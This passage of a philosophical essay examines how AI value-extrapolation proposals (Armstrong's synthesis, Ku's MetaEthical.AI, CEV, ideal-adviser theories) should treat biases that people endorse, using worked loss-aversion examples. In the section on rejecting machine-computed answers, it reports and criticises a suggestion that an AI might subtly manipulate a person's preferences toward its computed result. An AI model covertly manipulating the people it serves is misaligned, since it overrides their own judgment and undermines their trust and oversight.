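In 2019, Armstrong proposed starting with a fixed default method and letting people's wishes modify it only in certain ways. The wish "give extra weight to simple preferences" is acceptable because the AI can apply it while combining preferences, but "the final result should be simple" is not, because it concerns the outcome of the calculation it is supposed to guide. By the same test, Ana could ask the AI to count her approval double, but she couldn't use this route to demand that her λ equal 2.5. In the toy model, when the robot prefers a different method of synthesis, the result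 mixes that method with the default in proportion to their weights.

Armstrong's weighted sums assume that a wish can be partly satisfied, so they don't suit someone who wants all or nothing. He mentions people who would strongly prefer a moral theory to govern 100% of their values rather than 99.99%. If Ana cares mainly about making her own decisions about losses, a weight of 0.77, which moves her λ to 2.15, may displease her nearly as much as moving it to 1 would.

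### Rejecting whatever the machine computes

When Ana refused correction, she might have meant that no machine should tell her what she wants. Armstrong expects almost everyone to react this way and to reject or want to change any synthesis of their preferences, whatever it contains, because a machine produced it and handed it to them. He considers this a perfectly good meta-preference but says he has no way to include it. He compares this preference, "The best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used," to the self-referring statements that the logician Kurt Gödel used to show the limits of formal proof.

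In 2018 Armstrong had wondered whether the problem was serious. If Ana objects equally to every answer, her objection gives the AI no reason to prefer any of them, so the AI may as well ignore it. If she objects to some answers more than others, the AI can try to reduce her objection and weigh it against her other values.

The first half of this argument works only when comparing computed answers with each other. Another option is not to use the procedure on Ana at all, and an objection that applies equally to every computed answer counts fully in favor of that option. Yudkowsky at least planned for this possibility by having CEV shut itself down if people's extrapolated volitions opposed it.

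Armstrong later suggested involving the person in the work, an idea he credits to Tim Genewein. The AI could write a first draft and refine it with her. This fits his view that people object to having an answer imposed on them more than to the answer itself. It might satisfy Ana if the revisions are real and she can see their effect.

Armstrong also suggested that if we are confident the result is fairly safe, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" the person's preferences toward it. When a reader asked why, he explained that people's rebellious impulses could make the result unstable, because they would insist that their true preferences differed subtly from the computed ones. The reader replied that the AI could let people rebel and change the result if they asked, and that they might learn over time that being capricious didn't serve them well. The reader added that if people discovered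 the manipulation, they would trust the AI less and probably rebel more.

A further objection comes from Armstrong's own method. In 2018 he told the AI to disregard any future in which it had influenced the person's values, because opinions formed that way are poor evidence of what she wants. If Ana accepts her result after some gentle manipulation, she is in such a future. Her acceptance would make the result stable, but by Armstrong's standard it wouldn't show that the result was right. He also expects people's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly rewriting people to want what it computed. He doesn't say why those preferences wouldn't also rule out a subtler method.

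### Confident and ignorant

Armstrong wants a utility function because it is stable. Inconsistent preferences tend to drift, and he would rather settle them deliberately than leave the outcome to chance. But stability also preserves mistakes, so if Ana's approval of her loss aversion is ill-considered, she may have to live with its effects permanently.

Wei Dai raised this worry in comments on an outline that Armstrong published in March 2019. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies. He has also made long-standing contributions to AI safety and to the study of how philosophy works, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. He feared that the scheme would lock in people's values before anyone understood how to do philosophy well. He would worry less if Armstrong applied it to someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. But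 he thought many people have terrible meta-preferences, which the scheme would use to determine everything else they value. Different people's meta-preferences would also lead to different final values, and if there are moral truths that hold for everyone, those values can't all be right.

Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to people's preferences than to their meta-preferences. He said he was already working on the problem of "ignorant-yet-confident meta-preferences", partly because of Dai's comment. He didn't accept the argument from moral truth. He would defer to a moral theory if somebody gave him compelling reasons to follow it, but the idea of a single moral truth seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on the subject.

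Giving meta-preferences less weight does not reliably remove biases, because most biases are not meta-preferences. If the AI ignored both of Ana's higher wishes, L would return to 1 and the toss to −25. The manager who favors his own ethnic group would keep that favoritism even if he lost his approval of it. A prejudiced person who wishes he weren't would be worse off, because the AI would discount the wish that could have helped him. Someone also has to decide whose meta-preferences are terrible, which is a normative assumption of the kind the method was supposed to take from the person where it could.

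The approach works better when the ignorance is about facts. *Conditional meta-preferences* observes that many meta-preferences depend on facts about the world. If Ana approves of her loss aversion because she thinks that loss-averse people take better care of their belongings, the AI can find out whether they do. *Being wrong in ethics* suggests that if there is no God, one can break down a believer's longing to be in heaven praising God into simpler preferences that don't depend on the false belief. In one case in the toy model, the robot wants its future estimates to guide the synthesis but is wrong about what they will be, so the AI uses the correct ones. Similarly, Ana may want to be judged by how she will feel after some real losses, but wrongly expect to feel terrible.

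None of this helps with a meta-preference that rests on bad philosophy rather than false facts, which was the larger part of Dai's concern. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post from 2025, argues that we should be uncertain about what values are because nobody has settled the question yet. Anyone who agrees has a reason not to finalize any synthesis soon, even one that gives Ana everything she asks for.

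Armstrong accepts that his method will reproduce a person's bad values along with the good ones. If someone is bigoted and has the facts right, his utility function will be bigoted. Armstrong would address this later, when someone combines the utility functions of many people, by removing or toning down preferences for harm to others. He would tolerate milder cases, such as enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess. It is unclear how this would apply to the manager, who wants his own group hired and harms applicants from other groups only as a side effect.

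## Can the brain's decision algorithm show which biases are part of a person's values?

Armstrong's synthesis combines preferences that the AI finds in a person's mental models. June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, instead wants an AI to work out what a person values from a complete physical description of their brain. If this worked, it could show whether Ana really endorses her loss aversion, but not whether her endorsement should count. Ku settles that second question by assuming that a person's own standards are final.

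Ku calls the project MetaEthical.AI. Its introduction, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. Ku wrote the procedure as a program that isn't meant to be run, and thinks its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential." A real AI would use shortcuts, but Ku thinks it needs an accurate idea of what they approximate.

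### From brain states to preferences

The causal model describes how each state of Ana's brain leads to the next. It mentions no beliefs or wishes, so the AI first has to find a decision algorithm in it, meaning a description of Ana in terms of how likely she thinks things are, what she wants and how she chooses. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), lists what the best description should do:

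- It should match the brain's workings. The AI can let Ana's brain run and translate the result into a decision, or it can translate the brain's present state into beliefs and preferences and compute the decision from those. Both routes must give the same answer.
- It should compress, so that a short description accounts for much of what the brain does.
- Ana's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.
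- Her decisions should serve her preferences. This applies to her first-order utility function, which scores outcomes, and to her higher-order ones, which score ways of valuing and deciding.
- It should be ambitious, explaining as much as possible as decision-making.

Ku also calls this "maximizing charity." Armstrong and Mindermann proved that Ana's behavior fits more than one account of her, and charity helps to choose between them. An account on which she values nothing and follows a fixed routine is not ambitious. One on which she always picks what she values least makes her as irrational as possible. An account on which she values doing whatever she does is harder to exclude, because it is short and makes her perfectly rational, but probably nothing in her brain corresponds to such a wish.

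In the two sensible accounts that remain, Ana either cares 2.5 times as much about losses as about gains, or cares about both equally and inflates the losses by mistake. The first is more charitable, because it means that refusing the coin toss serves her preferences. So, other things being equal, the method classifies loss aversion as a value before anyone has considered whether she approves of it.

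Details of her brain could reverse that. Suppose her refusal depends on a forecast of how much losing will hurt. An accurate description of her would then include a desire to avoid pain and a false belief about how much pain to expect. Ku would express this person's utility function in terms of the things in the world that her concepts refer to, and her concept of pain presumably refers to the pain she would really feel. If losing really hurts her 1.5 times as much as winning pleases her, the toss has a value of +25. Studying her brain therefore has an advantage over studying only her choices.

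### Where Ana's approval enters

The AI next works out what Ana would value if she made better decisions about what to value. Ku had tried to extract people's criteria for such decisions and apply them directly, but came to think that the brain is too messy for this. In the revised version, the AI simulates every possible continuation of Ana, meaning every way she might go on from here, and combines the utility functions that result. (Like CEV, this breaks a ban on consulting corrected versions of her, since some continuations will have lost their loss aversion.)

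A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if it satisfies Ana's higher-order criteria well, and if it is free of distortion, which Ku calls agential identity. A distortion is a change in values that doesn't come from satisfying higher-order criteria, such as one caused by noise or mere association. Without the weight on agential identity, the AI might report values that aren't Ana's.

Take the two wishes that Ana had under Armstrong's method, one to keep her loss aversion, with a strength of 0.5, and one to be free of bias, with a strength of 0.8. Both are higher-order criteria. The next table multiplies the three weights, which is a simplification, and all the figures are invented:

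| How Ana goes on | Final λ | Fit with her criteria | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and keeps her loss aversion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.300 |
| She thinks it over and gives it up | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| A year among gamblers wears it away | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.016 |

The weighted average of λ is about 1.95, which makes the toss worth about +3. If Ana had no wish to keep her loss aversion, the first row would get no weight and the toss would be worth +50. If she had no wish to be free of bias, only the first row would count and the toss would be worth −25.

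The gamblers' influence on Ana hardly matters, because their company changed her, rather than her own criteria, even though she ends up with the λ that her wish to be free of bias recommends. Giving up her loss aversion after reflection does not reduce her agential identity. This is sensible, since a cruder measure of similarity to the present Ana would favor whatever traits she happens to have now.

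Likelihood is a bigger problem. If the first two continuations were equally likely, at 0.4 each, the toss would be worth about +22 instead of +3. Ana may be unlikely to give up her loss aversion because she hates giving things up. If so, the bias gains weight in this calculation whatever her criteria recommend.

The original version could not have represented any of this. Its utility functions only rank outcomes, and Ana and Ben both prefer winning 200 to no change, and no change to losing 100. Their different attitudes to losses affect only their choices between gambles. A commenter asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to rank lotteries as well.

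### "One person's bias may be another person's taste"

That remark comes from a commenter on the outline, who asked how Ku tells distortions from the values the AI is looking for. The commenter thought the same question would arise about the higher-order criteria. It also seemed to the commenter that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, so removing these might leave everybody alike.

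Ku replied that the concept of "distortion" is meant to correct for the influence of the particular circumstances in which the AI has to simulate Ana, not to cover everything irrational. A higher-order criterion that the person ends up rejecting is not a distortion, but more like a reason that other reasons overrule. One can still ask whether a criterion is rational, but only by appealing to another criterion, or to the same one if it applies to itself.

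This deals well with the worry about uniqueness. Only changes can be distortions, and Ana's λ isn't a change because she already has it. Ku doesn't believe in norms that hold for all agents, and adds that even a shared norm can preserve differences if it takes a person's current state into account. For example, the norm "keep the attitude to losses you grew up with" would leave Ana's λ at 2.5 and Ben's at 1.

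It is less helpful about biases that people endorse. If Ana's only relevant criterion is that she should keep minding losses, she has no other criterion that could overrule it. If that criterion also applies to itself, it may even support itself. Armstrong prevented such self-support by setting every value's endorsement of itself to zero, but Ku's reply leaves that possibility open.

Ku is officially neutral about what people's criteria are, but suspects that they are some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Ana's stubborn wish would then have to fit with her other judgments and principles. But Armstrong and Mindermann count reflective equilibrium among the approaches to finding human values that have all been underdefined and disputed. Ana may also have reached an equilibrium already, since she compared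 the economist's principle with her judgment about the toss and gave up the principle.

The definition of distortion also seems to make the result depend on when the AI examines Ana. Suppose that on Monday she has never thought about her loss aversion. On Tuesday the economist challenges her, and her dislike of losing things makes her want to keep the aversion. If the AI models her brain on Monday and simulates what follows, this new wish is a change produced by a bias, so it is a distortion and counts for little. If the AI models her on Wednesday, the same wish is one of her criteria, and the AI uses it to judge other changes.

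A similar problem arises for people whose rivalry for status makes them want to freeze their moral views. Ku thinks status games are no problem for the theory because the theory follows only correct reasoning from a person's fundamental norms. That answer works if someone reached the wish to freeze their views through bad reasoning, but not if the wish has become one of the norms they reason from.

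### Approval that isn't there

Philosophers have long studied the problem behind the first stage of the proposal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) recalls that David Lewis asked in 1974 how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the facts about him as a physical system. Lewis conceded that this was not a "real-life task", largely because nobody knows enough about Karl's brain. Ku assumes that knowledge, but Chalmers thinks we are also far from a complete theory of what gives a mental state its content. Theories that rely on how a state is used, such as what it leads a person to do, often allow several answers.

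Charity can narrow these down by crediting people with wishes they don't have. Frankfurt's wanton has no opinion about his craving and does nothing to get rid of it, although he could see a doctor. If the AI credits him with a wish to keep the craving, his inaction looks like a rational choice, and the AI mistakes him for the willing addict. Ana might likewise have kept her loss aversion all her life because she never thought about it. The demand for compression makes this mistake less likely, since an extra wish lengthens the description, but the wish may save more length than it adds if it explains enough of what she does.

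Research on artificial neural networks suggests that the danger is real even with full access to a system's internals. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a standard test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's, then check that altering one has the same effect as altering the other. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Even untrained language models with random settings passed perfectly for an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also found that several algorithms can match the same network.

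Requiring a simple translation helps, but not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added unit registers whether the subject is male or female but has no effect on anything. A simple translation can combine this unit with the part of the model that controls the verb, which makes it look in tests as though the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are". The paper also reports such false mechanisms in real models, in tasks on grammar and two-digit addition.

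Similarly, part of Ana's brain may register that someone is criticizing one of her habits, while an unrelated part makes her turn down offers. An AI that combined the two would infer that she wants to keep the habit.

These results from language models may not apply to brains, and Ku's requirements are stricter than those in the tests. A decision algorithm has to fit the brain's responses to all possible inputs, so a match is less likely to be a coincidence. In the 2025 study, simpler translations were enough once the models had more training, so preferring short descriptions does seem to help. But the study found no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Ku also has to balance simplicity against charity and ambition.

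### Approval that gets lost

The search could also miss wishes people have. Someone who often fails to act on a principle looks more rational if we suppose she never held it. Many of the Ohio subjects changed their first lottery choices once they saw that these conflicted with the axioms they had chosen, but a charitable reading of the first choices alone would be that the axioms meant nothing to them.

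An earlier attempt to find values in the brain raised a related worry. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) drew on a theory that three brain systems assign values to options. One plans ahead by predicting outcomes. Another repeats what worked before, so an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese will keep pressing it after someone poisons the cheese. The third automatically approaches pleasant things and withdraws from unpleasant ones. The post suggested that on reflection we might accept the planning system's values and reject the rest, which would make CEV easier to build. Yudkowsky distrusted such a convenient answer and imagined someone objecting, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

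A commenter wondered whether the inhibitions that had kept them from doing anything ugly might be there too. Others doubted that the systems are separate enough for anyone to keep one and drop the others.

Ku doesn't propose discarding any system, and the demand for ambition should lead the AI to interpret all of them if it can. But the planning system is the easiest to describe as pursuing goals. If Ana's aversion to losses is mostly automatic withdrawal, the AI might treat it as a fault in how she carries out her plans. She would then seem to approve of a fault, although she has in mind something she values.

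Ku's view of unexamined attitudes adds to this risk. Ku holds that conscious desires and first-order views don't matter much unless the standards people implicitly appeal to in reflection support them. A father who has never asked himself whether he should put his daughter first may have a standard that supports doing so without knowing it. If he has no such standard, his love could count for less than the manager's considered favoritism toward his own ethnic group.

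### What a perfect reading would leave open

Suppose the AI avoids all these mistakes and correctly finds that Ana endorses her loss aversion. With a causal model of her brain, it could also run the removal test by lowering λ to 1 in the model, and so find out whether her endorsement is self-sealing. Neither CEV nor Armstrong's weights include this check. Ku doesn't ask for it either, though the assumed model contains everything required to run it.

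But the father's approval of his love would fail that test, so the AI would still need a rule for how much such endorsements should count. Under Ku's rule, a person's criteria count, wherever they came from, because she uses them to decide what to value. An economist who thinks Ana's criterion is just an indirect expression of her bias could accept every fact about her brain and still reject that rule.

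## What if a person wants a bias corrected in one domain and kept in another?

So far, Ana has wanted the same attitude to losses everywhere. Many people would rather judge their pension coolly and their family warmly, much as people in the surveys wanted accurate estimates of success but approved of extra faith in a spouse. An extrapolation procedure can often respect both wishes by using a different rule in each domain. This becomes difficult when one decision belongs to two domains, or when changing a disposition in one domain also changes it in the other.

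### Cake and fairground rides

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong retells a joke about Sidney Morgenbesser, who can have apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. The waitress returns to say that there is also cherry pie, so he switches to blueberry. Most people would not want to choose like that. But suppose a dinner guest sees a large, a medium and a small slice of cake, and takes the medium one to avoid seeming greedy. If the large slice were gone, he would take the small one. As in the joke, his choice between two options depends on whether a third, which he rejects, is available. Armstrong thinks the guest can reasonably keep his general rule against such choices while holding a still higher preference for allowing this exception.

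The guest arguably breaks no rule, because taking the medium slice is modest when there is a larger one and greedy when there isn't. But Morgenbesser could offer the same defense, insisting that blueberry pie is a different dessert in a restaurant that serves cherry. We find the guest's description sensible because we understand his reason.

Armstrong's later research agenda discusses gut reactions that people endorse to different degrees. People are generally glad that they fear touching fire, but someone who is afraid of flying may want to lose that fear completely. On a fairground ride that we know to be safe, we want some fear, because the ride would be bland without it, but not crippling fear. An AI that could only keep or delete fear couldn't give us the amount we want on the ride.

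Some apparent conflicts disappear when we ask what a person means by "bias". A father may want to be "free of bias" and still put his daughter first, because he may never have counted fatherly love as a bias. If he agrees that his partiality is a bias but wants to keep it anyway, he is making an exception, like the guest. A procedure that used an economist's list of biases would not distinguish these two cases.

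A wish limited to one domain is a conditional wish, and Armstrong considers conditional wishes normal. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of a person who wants to keep a belief even against strong evidence, but would want to drop it if most of their social group did. Ana's condition is simpler. She wants to give gains and losses equal weight if a decision is about money.

### The inherited house

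Suppose Ana wants a λ of 1 for finance and 2.5 for keepsakes. She inherits her mother's house. Selling it would gain 200 for her pension and lose something she values at 100. If the house is a financial asset, selling is worth

200 − 1 × 100 = +100,

so she should sell. If it is a keepsake, selling is worth

200 − 2.5 × 100 = −50,

so she should keep it. She has made no mistake about the facts, and both of her wishes are clear. The answer depends on who classifies the house. A pension adviser would probably list it among her assets, while a brother who grew up there might be shocked to see it on the list.

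Under the finance rule Ana sells for anything above 100, and under the keepsake rule for anything above 250, so the classification matters only for offers between those prices. An AI could turn down 80 or accept 300 on her behalf without deciding whether the house is a financial asset or a keepsake.

Ana could classify the offers in between herself, but her loss aversion may influence how she does so. If she hates giving things up, she has a motive to call anything she is about to lose a keepsake, including the shares her grandmother left her and the savings account her father opened. Her finance rule would then apply to nothing. She could sort her possessions before anyone makes an offer, although a simple rule such as "everything I inherited is a keepsake" would still cover the shares.

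It may be better to divide the loss than to classify the house. Suppose that a share m of the 100 consists of memories and the rest is rent she could have earned. Selling is then worth

200 − 100 × (1 − m) − 2.5 × 100 × m = 100 − 150m,

which is zero when m is two thirds. If memories make up half of the loss, selling is worth +25. If they make up 80%, it is worth −20. Ana may find it easier to estimate this share than to decide whether the house is really an asset or a keepsake. But if she cherishes the house as the particular thing it is, in the way Cohen described, she may not think of its value as a sum of parts.

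### Rules for settling the conflict

Designers could also adopt a general rule for conflicts between a person's wishes. Four candidates give these results:

| Rule | The polite guest | Ana's house |
|---|---|---|
| The higher-level wish wins | Takes the medium slice | No answer, unless she has a wish about which of her two wishes should win |
| The more specific wish wins | Takes the medium slice | No answer, since neither wish is a special case of the other |
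| Each wish has a domain, and the domains are ranked | Takes the medium slice if manners rank above consistency | Keeps it if keepsakes rank above finance, and otherwise sells |
| Stronger wishes count for more | Depends on how much he cares about manners | Depends on how much she cares about each wish |

**The higher-level wish.** This rule works for the cake, but a higher-level wish is not always wiser. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich on John, a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. If someone asks John whether he cares more about that wish or about smoking, he may choose smoking. An AI following this rule would then have to leave his habit alone, even if the habit helped produce his answer. Stanovich thinks no level deserves special authority. He compares people to sailors repairing their boat at sea, who have to stand on some planks while they replace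 others and may be standing on a rotten one.

Letting the more specific wish prevail resembles a rule logicians use for generalizations with exceptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains. Birds usually fly and penguins usually don't, so we conclude that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly. The generalization about penguins takes priority because all penguins are birds, which makes it more specific. But some keepsakes have no financial value, and most financial assets are not keepsakes, so neither category is more specific than the other.

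Ana's house is more like another standard example. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so the two generalizations give no reason to prefer either conclusion about whether he was a pacifist. A skeptical reasoner draws neither. An AI that drew no conclusion would leave Ana's house unsold, the same result as under the keepsake rule. A "credulous" reasoner works out both conclusions so that someone can choose between them on other grounds. An AI could do this by showing Ana both sums.

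The specificity rule can also protect prejudice. Suppose the manager who favors his own ethnic group wants to treat everyone fairly, but also wants to prefer his own group when hiring accountants. His second wish is more specific, so the rule gives it priority. A narrow wish deserves priority only if the person had the general wish in mind and had a good reason for the exception, as the guest did.

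How far an exception extends also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether someone who learns that penguins don't fly should also doubt that they have other typical features of birds. One suggestion is to doubt only the features causally related to flying, such as strong forelimb muscles. Similarly, if Ana exempts the house from equal weighting, the AI should still tell her what a new roof would cost and correct her if she overestimates how much she would miss the house.

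Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed a method for machines whose priorities change with context. Their example is a car that should put pedestrian safety first in a busy city, speed first on a highway, and avoiding uneven ground first in a construction zone. A rough city street can fit two of these contexts, and the car then follows the priorities of whichever context ranks higher in a fixed order.

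This always produces an answer, but someone has to supply the ranking and decide which contexts each place belongs to. Rustagi and colleagues show how a program can infer the contexts from an expert's behavior. For keepsakes, the only expert is Ana, and her past choices are useful evidence only to someone who already knows which were mistakes.

Two sensible rules can also work badly together. Suppose Ana keeps a ring in the bank with her shares and treats it as an investment. It is worth 100 to her, so she sells it for 150. She then misses it as a keepsake. If she still thinks of the ring as hers, its absence feels like a loss of 2.5 × 100 = 250, so she buys it back for 240. Each trade looks like an improvement under the rule she is using at the time, but she ends up with the same ring and 90 less. If she puts the ring back in the bank, she could lose another 90 the same way.

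Rustagi and colleagues found that combining plans from different contexts can produce similar loops, in which a machine never reaches its goal. Their program keeps the plan for the higher-ranked context fixed and revises the lower-ranked one to fit it. If keepsakes ranked above finance, Ana's financial plan would have to account for the 240 she would pay to buy the ring back, so she would not sell it for 150.

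**Strength.** Suppose Ana's wish about finance has a strength of 0.8 and her wish about keepsakes has a strength of 0.5. A plain weighted average (simpler than Armstrong's formula) gives

λ = (0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5) / 1.3 ≈ 1.58,

which makes selling the house worth about +42. But the strength of a wish is not a measure of how far it applies to this house. Ana may care intensely about her pension and still regard the house as almost entirely a keepsake. If the AI ignored domains altogether, it would also use 1.58 for her shares and for her mother's letters, although she never asked for that figure anywhere.

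*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) proposes a finer method, inspired by the economist Amartya Sen, that ranks the basic elements of a person's preferences by how much they matter to her. Ana might be more attached to a particular comparison, such as preferring this house to 200 in her pension, than to either of her general rules. That would settle the case only if she has already decided about the house.

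It can also help to ask what each wish is for. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe someone who earns money to support their family but whose work begins to undermine that commitment. They suggest revising the goal of earning money so that it serves the family again. If Ana is saving so that her family can gather around her in old age, it makes little sense to sell the house where they gather. But she may need the money for heating instead. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that it is unclear which layer of a person's preferences should have authority.

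Armstrong is optimistic about compromises. He thinks even an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. Ana could rent the house out, or sell it and keep her mother's furniture.

### When one feeling serves both domains

Armstrong remarks that avoiding procrastination is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much. This is an example of the separability problem, in which a single mechanism may produce both a trait a person wants to lose and one she wants to keep, so correcting the first may weaken the second. Perhaps the same discomfort at the thought of losing things makes Ana nervous about shares and attached to her mother's house.

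Suppose a treatment lowers her λ for finance by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1, and lowers her λ for keepsakes by a fraction c of that amount. Even if everyone agrees that the house is a keepsake, selling it is now worth

200 − 100 × (2.5 − 1.5c) = −50 + 150c.

This is positive if c is more than one third. With c at 0.4, for example, her λ for keepsakes falls to 1.9 and selling is worth +10. Ana would then sell a house she had wanted to protect, and she might not complain, because the treatment would also have made her care less about losing it.

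This is a smaller problem for a procedure that only computes, such as Armstrong's synthesis, which could give losses a different weight in each domain regardless of how Ana's brain produces her feelings. CEV and Ku's proposal rely on predictions of how Ana might develop, and if those predictions are realistic, they will include the spillover too. The AI could instead model an Ana with exactly the two attitudes she asked for, but the real Ana might never be able to become that person.

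Instead of being treated, Ana could let someone else manage her pension with a λ of 1, and she could look at the results as seldom as possible. That would correct the decisions without changing the feeling. It would work less well for the house, because no manager can judge what the house means to her.

Cooler judgment also might not make her choices more consistent. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Stanovich cites the same research when he argues that struggling to bring desires into line with higher-order wishes can make those desires less stable, leaving people more sensitive to context and more likely to violate the axioms of rational choice.

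### Has Ana already decided?

All of these methods assume that Ana has some further view, such as a ranking of domains or an idea of how much of the house's value lies in memories, but she may have none. Stanovich thinks most people can realistically form at most about three levels of higher-order wishes outside social matters, and few people have considered in advance how to treat a house that is both an asset and a keepsake.

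Franklin and colleagues write that people often resolve unfamiliar dilemmas in ways that depend on their circumstances, their social environment and how someone presents the issue. Ana might want to sell the house after a meeting at the bank and to keep it after an evening with the family photographs. Franklin and colleagues add that people seem to want consistency, which is itself a higher-order preference. But wanting consistency doesn't help Ana choose, since she could consistently treat inherited houses as assets or as keepsakes.

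Asking Ana may also create the preference that the AI is trying to find. Kanwal and Tran argue that any method of eliciting preferences helps to form them. If Ana sees both sums, thinks about them for a month and decides to keep the house, she has still made a reasonable decision about her own life. But it would be a mistake to treat that decision as evidence of a ranking she had all along and to apply it to everything else she owns.

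If her answer keeps changing, she has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on either value of λ. She can probably sell the house next year, but if she sells now she may never get it back. This reason is weaker if the roof is leaking or she needs the pension soon.

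## Should an extrapolation procedure honor, override or weigh these endorsements?

Ana can put off selling her mother's house, but the designer of an extrapolation procedure has to decide in advance how much her endorsements count. There are three basic policies. Honoring an endorsement means keeping the endorsed disposition and obeying any ban on correcting it. Overriding it means following what a better-informed version of the person would want, whether or not the actual person agrees. Weighing it means counting it as one consideration among others.

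A man called Martin is a harder test of these policies than Ana or the father who puts his daughter first. He believes that prayer alone cures most infections. He forbids anyone to show him evidence against this, or to consult a model of him that has seen the evidence. He also wants an AI to close the hospitals and teach every child what he believes.

### Honoring: why should Ana answer to another Ana?

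Franklin and colleagues argue that any standard for improving Ana, such as calm reflection, is itself a meta-preference. If Ana doesn't share it, overriding her replaces her wish about herself with a designer's wish about her. They also observe that people can want to be a particular sort of person even when it puts them at a disadvantage, so showing Ana the disadvantages of her loss aversion doesn't prove that she is wrong to want it.

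In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) questions the authority of improved selves more generally. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and it warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

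A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, because "your counterfactual self does not bind you." Likewise, even if a corrected Ana would take the coin toss, the actual Ana can decide what to make of that fact about a hypothetical person.

This argument supports Ana better than it supports Martin. Carlsmith suggests treating idealized selves as advisers, to whom a person can defer as much or as little as he likes. Ana rejected the economist's advice after hearing it, whereas Martin refuses to hear any advice at all.

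Carlsmith also sees problems with letting people's present attitudes settle how to idealize them. Some people would lock in their beliefs early and stay permanently ignorant, and nobody could criticize their choice of procedure, because that choice would be the standard for everything else. Like Stanovich, he asks why attitudes about attitudes should have priority over other attitudes.

People's endorsements also change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He approves of this now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Honoring his present wish means overriding his later one. A lifelong ban on evidence raises the same problem if Martin would become curious at 60.

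### Overriding: a glass of bleach

Many philosophers identify a person's good with what he would want if he were fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, explain why with the example of a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, when it contains bleach. They add that we can't simply copy the informed man's desires. Someone going to the movies has good reason to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of him would already know them and have no wish to look.

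In 1986 Railton proposed a way around this, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. We imagine A+, a version of a person A with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. A+ doesn't need the session times, but he can want A to look them up.

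Theories like this are called ideal-adviser theories. In a related theory, the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) similarly proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

These theories give a strong reason not to follow an ill-informed ban. Suppose the man with the glass also forbids anyone to tell him what is in it. The bleach is no better for him, since he gave the order without knowing what he was refusing to learn. Martin is in the same position if he has a dangerous infection and wants to live.

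Overriding Ana's endorsement would not necessarily remove her loss aversion. Nothing in Railton's description of A+, a person's informed self, lowers that person's loss-aversion coefficient, λ. Ana's informed self would correct her forecast of how much pain she would feel, but that changes the answer only if avoiding pain is all she wants. To reach the economist's +50, a designer has to stipulate that A+ is also free of bias. Lewis lists which conditions are ideal as one of five questions his definition raises, and Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias in a person's values if there is no independent truth about value.

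In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised other difficulties, which Muehlhauser and Williamson apply to CEV. A person's outlook changes over the years, so she has many idealized selves, and they may disagree. An idealized self might also find ordinary life so limited compared with its own that it would think the actual person better off dead.

In a comment on their post, Yudkowsky suggested that this gloomy verdict may come from loss aversion, because the adviser sees an ordinary life as a huge loss compared with its own position. He expected the problem to disappear if the AI converted such judgments into a consistent scoring of outcomes. He thought the AI would probably have to do this anyway, since judgments relative to a starting point can give people circular preferences. The actual Ana would then have a sensible adviser, but it would lack the attitude she asked to keep.

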